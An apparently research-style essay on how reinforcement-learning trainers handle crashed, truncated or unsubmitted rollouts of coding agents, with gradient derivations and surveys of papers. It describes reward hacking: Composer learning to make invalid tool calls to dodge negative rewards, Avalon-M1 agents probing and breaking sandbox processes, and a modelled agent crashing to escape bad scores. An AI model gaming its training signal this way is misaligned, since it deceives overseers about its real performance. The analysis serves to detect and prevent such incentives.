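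Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping works for any early stop that comes from outside the environment, which would include a failed host machine. A crash the agent caused is a real ending, so the agent gets whatever reward it had earned, usually zero.

A fifth option is to keep the crashed rollout and estimate the reward it would have earned. In the group of eight, suppose a value function estimates 0.5 for both crashed rollouts. Using these estimates as rewards gives a mean of 0.5 and an advantage of zero for each crash, the same result as discarding. If one of the two agents had fixed the bug before crashing and its estimate was 0.9, the mean would be 0.55 and that rollout's advantage would be +0.35, so the update would reinforce the work it did before the crash.

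The method depends on accurate estimates, as Pardo and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs a value function, which PPO has but GRPO does not.

### Overlong filtering

Length limits cause the same problem in language model training. A trainer must cut off a response that reaches the maximum length, usually before it gives a final answer. By default, *DAPO* gave these truncated responses the same reward as wrong answers. The paper argues that this adds noise, because the model may be penalised for sound reasoning that was merely long. Its solution, overlong filtering, masks the loss of truncated responses.

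In *DAPO*'s experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 30 to 36. The paper added its techniques one at a time and measured each on top of the earlier ones, so the figure applies to one model and one order of additions. *DAPO* later added a gradual penalty for responses that came close to the length limit, which raised the score by another three points.

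Later papers tested the filter under other conditions, and several found that it had no effect or made results worse. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) is the most useful for understanding crashes because it compared scoring, masking and discarding directly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with groups of 16 and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of the main training run at this limit, about 40% of responses exceeded it.

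The report splits the accuracy on each problem into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot \bar r$$

where $p$ is the probability that a response finishes within the limit and $\bar r$ is the accuracy of those that finish. When truncated responses scored 0, the early gains came mainly from a rise in $p$, as the model learned to write less. Meanwhile $\bar r$ dropped sharply before it began to recover. The researchers hoped that masking or discarding truncated responses would make training concentrate on $\bar r$.

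Discarding raised $\bar r$, but the share of truncated responses grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking", meaning the model improved its measured reward without getting better at the task. Masking gave results between those of scoring and discarding, which fits the weak pull towards surviving rollouts in the group of eight.

When tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, where few responses are truncated, all three models reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The model trained without a mask used fewer tokens to reach that accuracy, so the final recipe scored truncated responses as failures. The report adds that one reason discarding didn't help may be that it left fewer and fewer usable responses in each batch.

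*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested the filter at four successive limits, starting each comparison from the same model:

| Length limit in training | Effect of overlong filtering |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | About equal |
| 32,000 | Worse than penalising |

At the longest limit, the model scored 62.3 on AIME 2025 with the filter and 63.5 without it. This gap could be due to chance, since the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for a comparable AIME score. The gap was wider on a set of programming problems, where the model scored 45.1 with the filter and 48.0 without it.

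The two papers report conflicting results for the shortest limit. The share of truncated responses can't easily explain the conflict, because it was about 30% at the start in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and about 40% in the Skywork run. The experiments started from different models, and neither result shows what would happen with a third.

*Part I* also found that filtering helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but did little with a limit of 20,000. Many of the responses truncated at the longer limit were repeating themselves, which supports the view that long limits mostly cut off attempts that are stuck.

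In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software. They warn against discarding rollouts that exceed the context limit, which is part of DeepSWE's "compact filtering". In their training, such rollouts often came from agents stuck in a loop. Discarding them removes the penalty for looping, so the agent may loop more often.

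Golubev and colleagues give no measurements of this effect, so this is a warning from an experienced team, not a controlled result. *Part I* reports the opposite for single responses to mathematics problems, where filtering reduced the share of truncated responses that were repetitive. But the concern makes sense for agents, which can repeat a failing command until the budget runs out. Golubev and colleagues instead used a penalty that grew with each step beyond a threshold.

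A compromise is to mask only the truncated responses that look worth protecting. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models on programming problems and masked a random share of the truncated responses that were not already wrong and whose last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them. Masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then fall. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher performance than masking all or none. The repetition test takes almost no compute, but it catches only exact repeats of a certain length.

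Song and colleagues found that early in training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of steps, tokens or time, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting its patch. Giving all of these rollouts zero lowered the average reward and eventually made training collapse. Yet 24.3% of the unsubmitted patches solved the task when graded. The trainer now submits whatever patch exists when the budget runs out, and gives it half the normal reward if it passes. This works because the sandbox is still running at that point, but after a crash the patch may have been lost with the container.

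## Whether discarding removes the pressure to avoid crashes

The claim that discarding crashed rollouts removes the pressure to avoid crashes rests on four premises:

- Training changes the agent only through the update, which depends on the group's mean and the loss.
- A discarded rollout counts in neither.
- The agent's actions affect whether its rollouts survive.
- The surviving rollouts do not teach the agent to avoid crashes by some other route.

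The premises about the mean and the loss follow from the definition of discarding. Whether agents affect their own survival is an empirical question, and the answer is different for a crash caused by a failed host machine than for one caused by full memory. The premise about the surviving rollouts is the least obvious. Removing the crashed rollouts changes the average against which the trainer compares the remaining ones, which can push the agent either towards crashing or away from it.

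### The expected update

For a single task, a rollout is a survivor if it ends without a crash or error. The survival probability $P$ is the chance that a rollout from the current policy survives, and $J$ is the mean reward among survivors. Moving the model's weights along the gradient $\nabla P$ makes survival more likely, and moving them along $\nabla J$ raises the survivors' mean reward.

If a crash earns 0, the expected reward of an attempt is $PJ$. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* splits accuracy under a length limit in the same way. By the product rule,

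$$\nabla(PJ) = P\,\nabla J + J\,\nabla P$$

The term $J\,\nabla P$ is the pressure to avoid crashes. It is zero if the agent can't affect whether a rollout crashes, or if the rollouts that don't crash get no reward.

Comparing this with the other treatments takes some simplifying assumptions. The group is large enough for its mean to be a fixed number $b$. The trainer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and it averages the loss over every rollout it started. If it masks or discards the crashes, only survivors contribute tokens, and the expected update is

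$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_C\,(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\bigr] = \nabla(PJ) - b\,\nabla P = P\,\nabla J + (J-b)\,\nabla P$$

Here $o$ is the rollout, $R$ is its reward, and $\mathbf{1}_C$ is 1 if the rollout survives and 0 if it crashes. The first step works because reinforcing surviving rollouts in proportion to their reward raises $PJ$, and reinforcing them all equally raises $P$.

Whether any pressure to avoid crashes remains depends on the baseline $b$. Let $P$ be the probability that a rollout finishes without crashing, and $J$ the expected reward of rollouts that finish. Masking keeps the crashes' zero rewards in the mean, so $b = PJ$. Discarding removes them, so $b = J$ and the pressure disappears. Retrying from the start also leaves only completed rollouts, but it refills the group, which removes the factor $P$ from the update as well. If each crash receives a penalty $c$, the expected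 reward is $PJ - c(1-P)$, which adds $c\,\nabla P$ to the update.

| Treatment of crashes | Expected update | A crash counts as if it had earned |
|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | $P\,\nabla J + J\,\nabla P$ | $0$ |
| Score as $-c$ | $P\,\nabla J + (J+c)\,\nabla P$ | $-c$ |
| Mask after scoring as 0 | $P\,\nabla J + J(1-P)\,\nabla P$ | $PJ$ |
| Discard | $P\,\nabla J$ | $J$ |
| Retry from the start | $\nabla J$ | $J$ |

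As the last column shows, discarding a crash has the same effect, on average, as giving it the survivors' mean reward. A crash left out of the loss doesn't push the policy in any direction, and neither would a crash whose reward equaled the baseline.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the core of this derivation for responses cut off at a length limit. It shows that removing these responses from both the baseline and the loss optimises reward among completed responses only, while keeping them in the baseline but not the loss restores a term that favours completion. Its formulas are averages over completed responses, so multiplying them by $P$ gives the lines for discarding and masking. The same algebra applies to crashes if "completed" is read as "survived", and the lines for penalties and retries follow from it.

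The result for discarding also holds for small groups. The gradient of a survivor's log-probability is the sum of a part specific to that rollout and a part, $\nabla \log P$, common to all survivors. When the trainer discards crashes, the survivors' advantages sum to zero, with or without dividing by the standard deviation, so the common part cancels exactly. Under masking, the survivors' advantages sum to a positive number (+0.75 in the earlier group of eight), so some of the push towards survival remains.

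Masking crashed rollouts keeps a fraction $1-P$ of the pressure to avoid crashes that scoring them as failures provides. That fraction is one twentieth at a 5% crash rate and one half at a 50% rate, so an agent that rarely crashes gets very little pressure to keep avoiding crashes.

The pressure to avoid crashes also depends on how hard the task is. If rollouts that don't crash solve a hard task 5% of the time, scoring crashes as 0 multiplies $\nabla P$ by only 0.05, because most rollouts that crash would have failed anyway. The penalty of 0.2 that *Explore More, Drift Less* used for software repair would raise that factor fivefold, to 0.25. On a task that rollouts solve half the time when they don't crash, the same penalty would raise the factor by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7.

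Scoring a crash as 0 is safe only if no other outcome scores lower. In the mathematics training that Zhou, Mang and colleagues ran, a wrong answer earned −1. If a crash earned 0 in such a scheme, it would score higher than a wrong answer, and if $J$ were negative, the term $J\,\nabla P$ would push the agent towards crashing. To treat a crash as a failure, a trainer has to give it whatever reward the scheme gives a failure.

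### Crashes that strike at random

Suppose host machines kill 5% of rollouts whatever the agent does. Then $P$ is 0.95 for every policy, so $\nabla P$ is zero. Scoring, masking and discarding the crashes all give an expected update of $0.95\,\nabla J$. Discarding them therefore removes no pressure to avoid crashes, because scoring them wouldn't teach the agent to avoid them.

Scoring crashes as failures adds noise to the update. If rollouts that don't crash succeed 80% of the time, the mean squared advantage per attempt is about 0.18 when the trainer scores crashes as 0 and 0.15 when it discards them. Provided that rollouts have gradients of similar size, scoring crashes raises the update's variance by about 20% without changing its expected direction. If rollouts that don't crash succeed 95% of the time, the variance almost doubles.

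*ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents through complete agent programs running in remote sandboxes, describes sandbox failures as unrelated to the model. Its trainer excludes rollouts with explicit failures, such as HTTP errors or a sandbox that would not initialise, from both the advantage calculation and the update. A failed initialisation must be unrelated to the model, but an HTTP error is unrelated only if the agent's own commands did not bring the server down.

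Faults that occur at a constant rate per action don't fit this case. They make $\nabla P$ favour short rollouts, so scoring them as failures creates the pressure to hurry described earlier, while discarding them does not.

### A risky method and a safe one

Suppose an agent can attempt a task in two ways. Method A crashes in 30% of rollouts and succeeds in 60% of the rest. Method B never crashes and succeeds in 50% of rollouts. Across all rollouts, A succeeds only 42% of the time, so training that scores crashes as 0 favours B. Discarding the crashes raises A's measured success rate to 60%, so training favours A instead.

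Suppose the agent begins by using each method half the time. Then 15% of rollouts crash, and the success rate is 46% across all rollouts and 54% among those that don't crash. Discarding crashes has the same effect as scoring each one 0.54, so A appears to earn an average of 0.58 and B 0.50. Training moves the agent towards A, and A continues to appear better throughout. Once the agent uses only A, its crash rate has doubled to 30% and its success rate across all rollouts has fallen to 42%. But if the team's charts leave out crashed rollouts, they show the success rate rising from 54% to 60%.

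Masking doesn't reverse the preference here. It makes a crash count as 0.46, the mean reward over all rollouts, zeros included, whether there are eight or eight hundred, so A appears to earn 0.56. Some pressure to avoid crashes remains, but it is too weak to outweigh A's better results. Scoring each crash as −0.2 would lower A's expected reward to 0.36.

Which method is better depends on where the agent will work. If A crashes only because the training sandbox has less memory than users' machines, A is better, and discarding crashed rollouts trains the agent to use it. If users' machines fail in the same way, B is better, and discarding trains the agent to use the wrong method. The trainer can't tell from the rewards which case applies.

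### Crashing when failure is likely

The third possibility is more troubling, because the agent need not gain anything useful from the risk. Suppose half the rollouts of a task reach a hopeless state, for example because the agent has rewritten the wrong module and has too few steps left to undo it. The other half succeed. Of the hopeless rollouts, a share $q$ crash and the rest submit a wrong patch. Half of all attempts succeed whatever $q$ is, but only $1 - q/2$ of them survive, so

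$$J = \frac{1/2}{1 - q/2} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

The success rate among rollouts that don't crash is 50% if no hopeless rollout crashes, 67% if half of them do and 100% if all of them do. A trainer that discards crashes optimises this rate, and the agent can raise it by crashing more often when it is about to fail. Scoring crashes as 0 gives the agent no reason to prefer a crash to a wrong patch or the reverse, and scoring them below 0 makes a crash worse than a wrong patch.

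Training can encourage crashes even when crashed rollouts are discarded, because the remaining rollouts still affect how likely a crash is. If four rollouts in a group of eight succeed, two submit wrong patches and two crash, the mean reward after discarding is 0.67 and each wrong patch has an advantage of −0.67. The update makes every command in those two wrong-patch rollouts less likely, including the ones with which the agent kept working after it could no longer succeed. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, the alternatives become more likely, including commands that crash the sandbox.

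Each alternative's probability rises roughly in proportion to its current value. A crashing command that the agent never tries therefore gains almost nothing, and training can make crashes frequent only if the agent already crashes occasionally by accident.

If the agent crashes in every rollout it would otherwise fail, discarding the crashes leaves only successes. Every advantage in the group is then zero, so the update can't undo the habit of crashing. A trainer that filters tasks as *DAPO* does might then drop the task as solved, even if the agent still fails it half the time.

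When the whole rollout gets a single advantage, discarding favours a crash whenever the chance of success from the current state is below the survivors' average, even if the agent could still succeed. On a task that survivors solve 80% of the time, an agent with a 60% chance of finishing correctly has an expected advantage of −0.2 if it continues and zero if it crashes. Masking has the same flaw, but the threshold is somewhat lower because a crash counts as $PJ$ instead of $J$.

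A value function, which GRPO lacks, can help because it estimates the outcome from each state separately. Zhou, Mang and colleagues point out that their result for whole responses need not hold for individual tokens. A value function trained only on surviving rollouts compares each token with the average of the surviving continuations from that point. In a hopeless state that average is 0, so a wrong patch is no worse than expected and continuing is not penalized.

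### What discarding did to response length

The best experimental evidence on discarding comes from responses that are cut off at a length limit. In the Skywork experiment, discarding them made truncation more common and lowered overall accuracy. Zhou, Mang and colleagues found a more extreme effect with PPO. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 open-ended programming problems, in batches of 512 responses, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed truncated responses from both the policy update and the value function's training, the share of responses that hit the limit rose towards 100%. The reward among completed responses increased throughout, but the reward over all responses stayed low.

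They also tried removing truncated responses from the policy's update only, so that the value function still learned from them. This resembles masking, and it gave less truncation and the highest overall reward of the three runs. The run was still unstable, with a spike in truncation near step 160. When they repeated this version with three different initialisations of the value function, two collapsed.

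Scoring the truncated responses normally did not solve the problem either, as reward collapsed repeatedly in that run. The paper attributes the collapses partly to noise from the truncated responses. The experiment therefore supports the derivation's prediction about discarding, but it also suggests that scoring everything has risks.

Two other teams saw responses grow longer under masking. Li and colleagues found that masking more of the truncated responses made outputs lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of the eligible responses sped up this growth about as much as masking all of them. *Part I* reports that models trained with the filter at a 20,000-token limit tended to write longer responses than models trained without it.

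These results apply only partly to crashes. Longer reasoning often improves an answer, so length and reward tend to rise together among responses that finish, and reasoning at length under a length limit is a natural example of the risky method. The behavior that causes most crashes has no comparable benefit. Running out of memory doesn't usually make a patch better, although running a larger test suite or more processes at once might.

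*Arrive and Survive* (2026) supports the general point that a learner has to account for attempts that failure cuts short. It studies agents that learn to reach goals from the states they visit, in simulated navigation and locomotion tasks where a failure ends the episode. The original method learned how the observed futures compared with one another but ignored how much of the future was lost to failure, so it overvalued risky behaviour. The paper's correction weights the learning by the share of the future that survives and adds the logarithm of that share to the policy's objective. Agents trained with it survived more often and reached more goals. The method differs from GRPO, but GRPO lacks the same information when crashed rollouts are discarded.

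### Composer's broken tool calls

The closest real case of an agent learning to escape bad scores is Composer, the agent built into Cursor's code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training it on interactions with users. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model about every five hours.

When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a request to read a file or run a command that the software could not carry out. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as negative.

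This closely matches the hopeless-state case. The agent had a way to keep its rollouts out of the training data, and it used it more when it was more likely to fail. The remedy, giving the bad ending a bad score, also follows from the derivation.

Jackson and colleagues describe the case in a short paragraph and don't report how common the broken calls became or how quickly the fix worked. An invalid tool call is also much easier to produce than a crash. The model only has to write a malformed request, which it sometimes does by mistake anyway, while a crash requires a command that brings down the sandbox. The case shows that discarding rollouts can teach an agent to avoid being scored, but how readily an agent would learn to do this by crashing is still unknown.

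### Whether agents affect their own survival

In at least some cases, an agent with a shell affects $P$ through its choice of commands, because some commands crash the sandbox and others don't. Huang and colleagues, for example, traced a kernel crash to a `grep` search.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this in a large training run. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents on tasks from 147 environments. Staff audited the run every one to three days, looking at 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Among other things, they checked how many sessions had ended because of an environment or infrastructure error.

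The audits found faults that killed sessions in many environments. The causes included sandbox limits, stalled servers, exhausted memory and large file transfers, and the team merged fixes in 49 environments. Many of these faults are hard to classify because both the platform and the agent contribute to them. For example, a large transfer that breaks a session exposes a weakness in the platform, but the agent chose to make the transfer.

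In 25 environments, some agents probed the platform instead of working on the task. In one security exercise, this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents interfered with processes and system files that the sandbox depended on, and each time this ended the agent's own session. So at least some early endings in this run resulted directly from what the agent chose to do.

Zarov and colleagues also rejected a design in which the grader would run the agent's program inside an extra layer of isolation and raise an error whenever the isolation failed. They rejected it because an agent could disable the isolation and so turn every grade into an error, which would abort the session without scoring it. They chose instead to record the failed isolation in the result's metadata and let the grading continue. As in the hopeless-state case, an agent that controls whether an error occurs can decide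 whether its work gets a score.

They also warn of the opposite problem in their list of lessons. The trainer can retry or drop a lost session, but it learns from a false zero as though the agent had really failed. They write that false zeros "correlate with behaviour" and therefore bias learning as well as adding noise. This counts against scoring every crash as a failure, and also against dropping every crash, since dropping errors that correlate with the agent's behaviour leaves a biased sample of rollouts.

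None of this shows that agents learned to crash to escape a bad score. Zarov and colleagues describe the acts as probing, and they give counts but don't report whether these changed over training. Agents may have ended the session by accident while exploring or looking for a shortcut to the answer. The team rejected the other design because it foresaw the danger, so nobody observed what agents would have done under it.

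No published experiment appears to test directly whether discarding crashes removes the pressure to avoid them. The run that *Explore More, Drift Less* proposed, with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure, would be a start. A better test would be to train two copies of an agent from the same checkpoint, discarding crashes for one and scoring them for the other, and record every crash along with the task's difficulty. If crashes are random, the two copies should crash equally often. If a risky method scores well in the rollouts that don't crash, the copy trained with discarding should crash more often on tasks where that method is available. If agents learn to crash to avoid bad scores, that copy's crashes should become more concentrated in rollouts that were already going badly.

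A team can look for the problem without a second run by plotting $P$, $J$ and $PJ$ separately. If $J$ rises while $PJ$ stays flat or falls, the surviving rollouts are getting better only because more of the bad attempts are being discarded.

### Whether crashes are common enough to matter

Crashes may be too rare for any of this to matter. Zhou, Mang and colleagues show that, for a fixed baseline, leaving truncated responses out of the policy update changes its expected direction by at most an amount proportional to the share of responses truncated. The same bound applies to crashes. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* puts faulty sandbox feedback below 2% after repairs, so a well-maintained system should lose little at any one step by discarding its crashes.

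*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, makes the same distinction. Masking truncated responses does no harm when they are only a few in a large batch. In the run it describes, however, a large share of good responses regularly hit the limit. Masking them left too few responses in each group for their rewards to differ, so the gradient faded and the reward went flat. The loss did not reveal the cause. Raising the limit fixed the problem by letting the good responses finish.

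But a bound on one update barely limits the combined effect of thousands. In the example with two methods, suppose the agent uses method A in only 1% of attempts, so the overall crash rate is only 0.3%. Discarding still makes A look 7 percentage points better than B, nearly the same as the 8 points when the agent uses A half the time. Training shifts the agent toward A in both cases, but the shift starts more slowly when few rollouts use A. A low crash rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence about the rate at the end, and teams should watch whether it grows.

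A low average crash rate can also hide a high rate on particular tasks. If 2% of all rollouts crash but nearly all the crashes occur on tasks that need a lot of memory, $P$ on those tasks may be far below 0.98. This matters because the group's mean is calculated separately for each task.

### What survivors can teach

Another reply is that the agent learns to be careful anyway. Many commands that sometimes crash a sandbox more often cause a smaller problem, such as an error message, a slow machine or a timeout that uses up a few turns. The trainer keeps the rollouts with these smaller problems, and their rewards are lower as a result. In the derivation, careless commands lower $J$ as well as $P$, so the term $P\,\nabla J$ discourages them even when the trainer discards every crash.

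This is true whenever the risky behaviour also does worse among surviving rollouts. If method A succeeded in only 45% of surviving rollouts, discarding crashes would favour B, just as scoring them as failures does. Trainers can discourage risky behaviour further by penalising recoverable errors. Zarov and colleagues apply a small penalty to every token of a step whose tool call raised an error, and a larger one to malformed calls. But such penalties affect only the rollouts kept in the update, and they can make an agent too cautious, as ToRL suggests its own penalty may have done.

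The argument is weaker when it appeals to lost work. A human programmer who lost an hour of progress to a crash would learn to save more often. But when the trainer discards an agent's crashed rollout, the training team pays for the wasted compute and the lost work has no effect on the policy's update. The agent can learn from the lost work only if the rollout continues, for instance because the trainer restarts the container and the agent has to repeat the work with fewer steps left.

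This reply also doesn't cover the hopeless-state case. A crash in that case replaces a wrong patch, so no useful work is lost and the results of the remaining rollouts look better. The agent learns nothing from early, recoverable errors about how to end a rollout that will fail anyway.

### Good behaviour on bad machines

The most serious objection to scoring every crash as a failure is that it penalizes agents for faults they did not cause. *iCoder-27B* (2026) reports this problem in the training of an industrial coding model. Some evaluations failed before they reached the model's code, because of missing data or mismatched tools, and the model was learning from these failures as if it had caused them.

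The solution was to retry an attempt only when it hit an error on a closed list of system errors. Any other failure counts against the model. If an attempt still can't be judged, the trainer leaves it out of the group comparison and divides the loss by the number of valid attempts.

The derivation supports this division of labour. Suppose host failures and agent-caused crashes are independent, with survival probabilities $P_h$ and $P_a$, and the agent has no influence on $P_h$. If the trainer discards the host failures and scores the agent's crashes as 0, the expected update is

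$$P_h\,\nabla(P_a J) = P_h\,(P_a\,\nabla J + J\,\nabla P_a)$$

The factor $P_h$ only changes the size of the update. The agent is under the full relative pressure to avoid its own crashes, and it is not penalized for the host's.

Most of this benefit doesn't require perfect labels. Suppose the trainer mistakes a random 10% of the agent's crashes for host failures and discards them. If the agent would otherwise avoid crashing 90% of the time, and the rollouts that don't crash succeed half the time, about 91% of the pressure to avoid crashes remains. That small loss is probably worth accepting to avoid punishing the agent every time a host fails.

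The calculation assumes that the mistakes are random, but they usually aren't, because a rule based on error messages tends to excuse the same kind of crash every time. Discarding those crashes has the same effect as giving them the average reward of the rollouts that are kept, however accurate the rule is overall. If the agent can trigger the excused error, training can favour doing so on tasks the agent is likely to fail, much as it favoured Composer's broken tool calls. A list of excused errors is therefore safest if it contains only failures the agent cannot cause, such as a sandbox that never started. Errors the agent might have caused are better scored as failures unless separate evidence, such as a log from the host machine, shows otherwise.

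## What the reports on DeepSWE, SWE-RL, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax say

The GLM-5 team discards rollouts whose sandbox crashed, on the grounds that such crashes have nothing to do with the model. The DeepSWE team masks rollouts that ran out of time or steps, so that an agent gets no credit for a fix it never submitted. The first SWE-RL project had no sandbox crashes because it ran no code during training. All three choices keep some undeserved rewards out of the update, but they differ greatly in how much they push the agent to finish its work.

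### Agents that never submit

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a software-repair agent that the company and the research team Agentica built from Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 4,500 tasks, in groups of eight rollouts. After 200 training steps, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%.

DeepSWE handles timeouts differently before and after the agent submits its patch. Before submission, it masks any rollout that reaches the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. The team calls this compact filtering and presents it as an extension of *DAPO*'s overlong filtering to agents. After submission, a selected sample of the project's tests has five minutes to run, and the reward is 0 if a test fails or the time runs out.

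The team uses compact filtering mainly because an agent can pass the tests by accident. In the date-library task, for example, an agent might fix the date-reading code at step 10, fail to notice, and edit unrelated files for the next forty steps until it hits the step limit. If the grader then tests whatever is in the container, the rollout can receive a reward of 1, and training reinforces the forty aimless steps along with the fix. According to Together AI, such behaviour accumulates until the reward collapses. With the filter, the agent is rewarded only if it decides the work is finished, which should encourage it to test more carefully before submitting.

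This is a good reason not to reward unsubmitted patches, but a reward of 0 would also withhold the credit, and it would discourage the agent from running out of steps, which masking mostly doesn't do. The training collapse that Song and colleagues saw when they scored every such rollout 0 is a better argument for masking. However, their half reward for unsubmitted patches that pass keeps some of the credit that the DeepSWE team wanted to remove.

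The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with and without compact filtering. The filter prevented or delayed reward collapse. But the comparison has no run in which the filtered rollouts scored 0, so we can't tell whether the benefit came only from withholding credit or also from withholding the penalty.

The benefit may also depend on a short context limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and *Part I*, overlong filtering helped mainly at short limits. The *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, in the documentation for rLLM, the open framework behind the project, includes a script that trains with a context of 16,000 tokens. The agent had 64,000 in the main evaluation.

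In a training run with the filter on, the agent wrote less at each step but took more steps. The team counts this as a second benefit, since the agent was spreading its reasoning across the task. The extra steps are also what we would expect from a rule that removes most of the penalty for using them up. Golubev and colleagues warned that such a rule would no longer penalise agents stuck in a loop. The average number of steps can't separate careful testing from aimless looping, but counting the rollouts that hit the step limit over the course of training would help.

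### What the masked rollouts do to the baseline

The published description of compact filtering doesn't specify whether a masked rollout's reward still counts in the baseline. The word "mask" suggests that it does, because the team describes masking only the loss. rLLM's example confirms that the training used the filter but doesn't show the order of the steps.

The order matters more here than it does for crashes, because an unsubmitted patch can earn 1. DeepSWE's trainer compares each reward with the mean of the other seven in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose three agents submit correct patches, three submit wrong ones and two run out of steps. If the grader also tests the two unsubmitted patches, the advantages depend on how those patches do:

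| The two unsubmitted patches | Each submitted success | Each submitted failure | Sum over the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | +0.71 | −0.43 | +0.86 |
| One passes | +0.57 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Both pass | +0.43 | −0.71 | −0.86 |
| Removed before the baseline | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

When both unsubmitted patches fail, the advantages of the six submitted rollouts sum to a positive number, so the update pushes the agent towards submitting. When both pass, the sum is negative and the update pushes the agent away from submitting, even though the filter is meant to encourage deliberate submission.

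The earlier derivation gives the general rule. Let $P$ now be the probability that the agent submits in time, $J$ the mean reward of submitted patches and $K$ the mean reward of unsubmitted ones. Putting $b = PJ + (1-P)K$ into the expected update for masking gives

$$P\,\nabla J + (1-P)(J-K)\,\nabla P$$

$K$ was 0 for crashes, but it can be higher for unsubmitted patches because they sometimes pass. In Song and colleagues' training, they passed at a rate of 0.243. If submitted patches pass 40% of the time, a $K$ of 0.243 removes about 60% of the pressure to submit that masking would otherwise leave. A trainer can avoid this by setting the reward of every unsubmitted patch to 0 before computing the baseline, even if it then masks the rollout.

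At first, thousands of containers from training and parallel experiments overloaded and crashed Docker, the program that ran them. The team moved the containers to Kubernetes, a system that spreads them over many machines, and loaded the images onto local disks in advance. Together AI doesn't explain what happened to the rollouts in progress when Docker crashed. The 20-minute timeout would have ended any that hung, and compact filtering would then have masked them as if the agent had been slow.

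The five-minute limit on tests can also cause correct patches to score zero. The official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30 minutes, but the team chose the shorter limit to speed up training. Amazon's grader rejected correct patches under the same limit. DeepSWE runs only a sample of the tests, which makes such errors less likely, but they could still happen on a slow machine.

### Training without a sandbox

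The surest way to avoid sandbox crashes is to have no sandbox. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on past bug fixes from GitHub without running any of the code. The prompt contains the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model responds with its reasoning and a set of edits. The trainer compares those edits with the fix that the project's human developers accepted:

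$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity to the accepted patch, from 0 to 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A standard Python text-comparison function measures the similarity, so no container can crash and no test can time out. A bad ending here means badly formatted output, which the model always causes. A response that hits the 16,000-token context limit before finishing its edits would presumably also count as malformed.

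The penalty ranks malformed output below every patch, even one with nothing in common with the accepted fix. The model therefore can't improve its score by breaking the format on tasks it is likely to fail, as Composer did when Cursor discarded its invalid tool calls. Groups have 16 rollouts, and the method divides by the group's standard deviation, so if one response is malformed and the other 15 score equally, it gets the same heavy penalty as the lone crash in the software-repair example from *Explore More, Drift Less*. That is less risky here because the host can't cause a formatting mistake.

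However, similarity is a poor measure of whether a patch works. A 150-character patch with one wrong character can leave the bug in place and still earn a similarity of 0.993. A correct fix written in a different way may score much lower. The model nevertheless solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training had no crashes because it ran no code, but the evaluation generated 500 patches per task and ran tests to help choose one.

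### Bringing execution back

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers trained an agent that does run code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta had introduced in *CWM* (2025) and reused the training system from that work. One model plays two roles in Docker containers: an injector that puts a bug into a working project and writes the files needed to test for it, and a solver that tries to repair the bug. Self-play training raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 percentage points.

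The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Taken literally, this formula gives a crashed sandbox −1, the same as a wrong patch, but the paper has no explicit rule for crashed rollouts. Its appendix mentions "system error" among the types of failure whose relative weights matter, so system errors may have received a reward, but the paper doesn't give the value. The researchers also thank two colleagues for help with container infrastructure problems, so crashes probably did occur.

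Because a correct patch earns +1 and a wrong one −1, a crash scored as 0 would earn more than a wrong patch. Masters and colleagues found that some training code does turn errors into a reward of 0. For groups of eight, Wei, Sun and colleagues calculate that the injector does best with bugs that the solver fixes about 20% of the time. The solver's expected reward on such a bug is −0.6, so a crash scored as 0 would have an advantage of about +0.5, and training would encourage the commands that led to it.

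A crash can also change the injector's reward, which depends on the share $s$ of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails its validity checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The injector gets the highest reward for bugs that are hard but not impossible to solve. If one of eight solver attempts succeeds, the injector's reward is 0.775. If a host failure kills that one attempt, the solve rate $s$ becomes 0 and the reward drops to −0.8. Discarding the crashed attempt leaves seven failures, so $s$ is still 0, and only a retry could restore the lost success.

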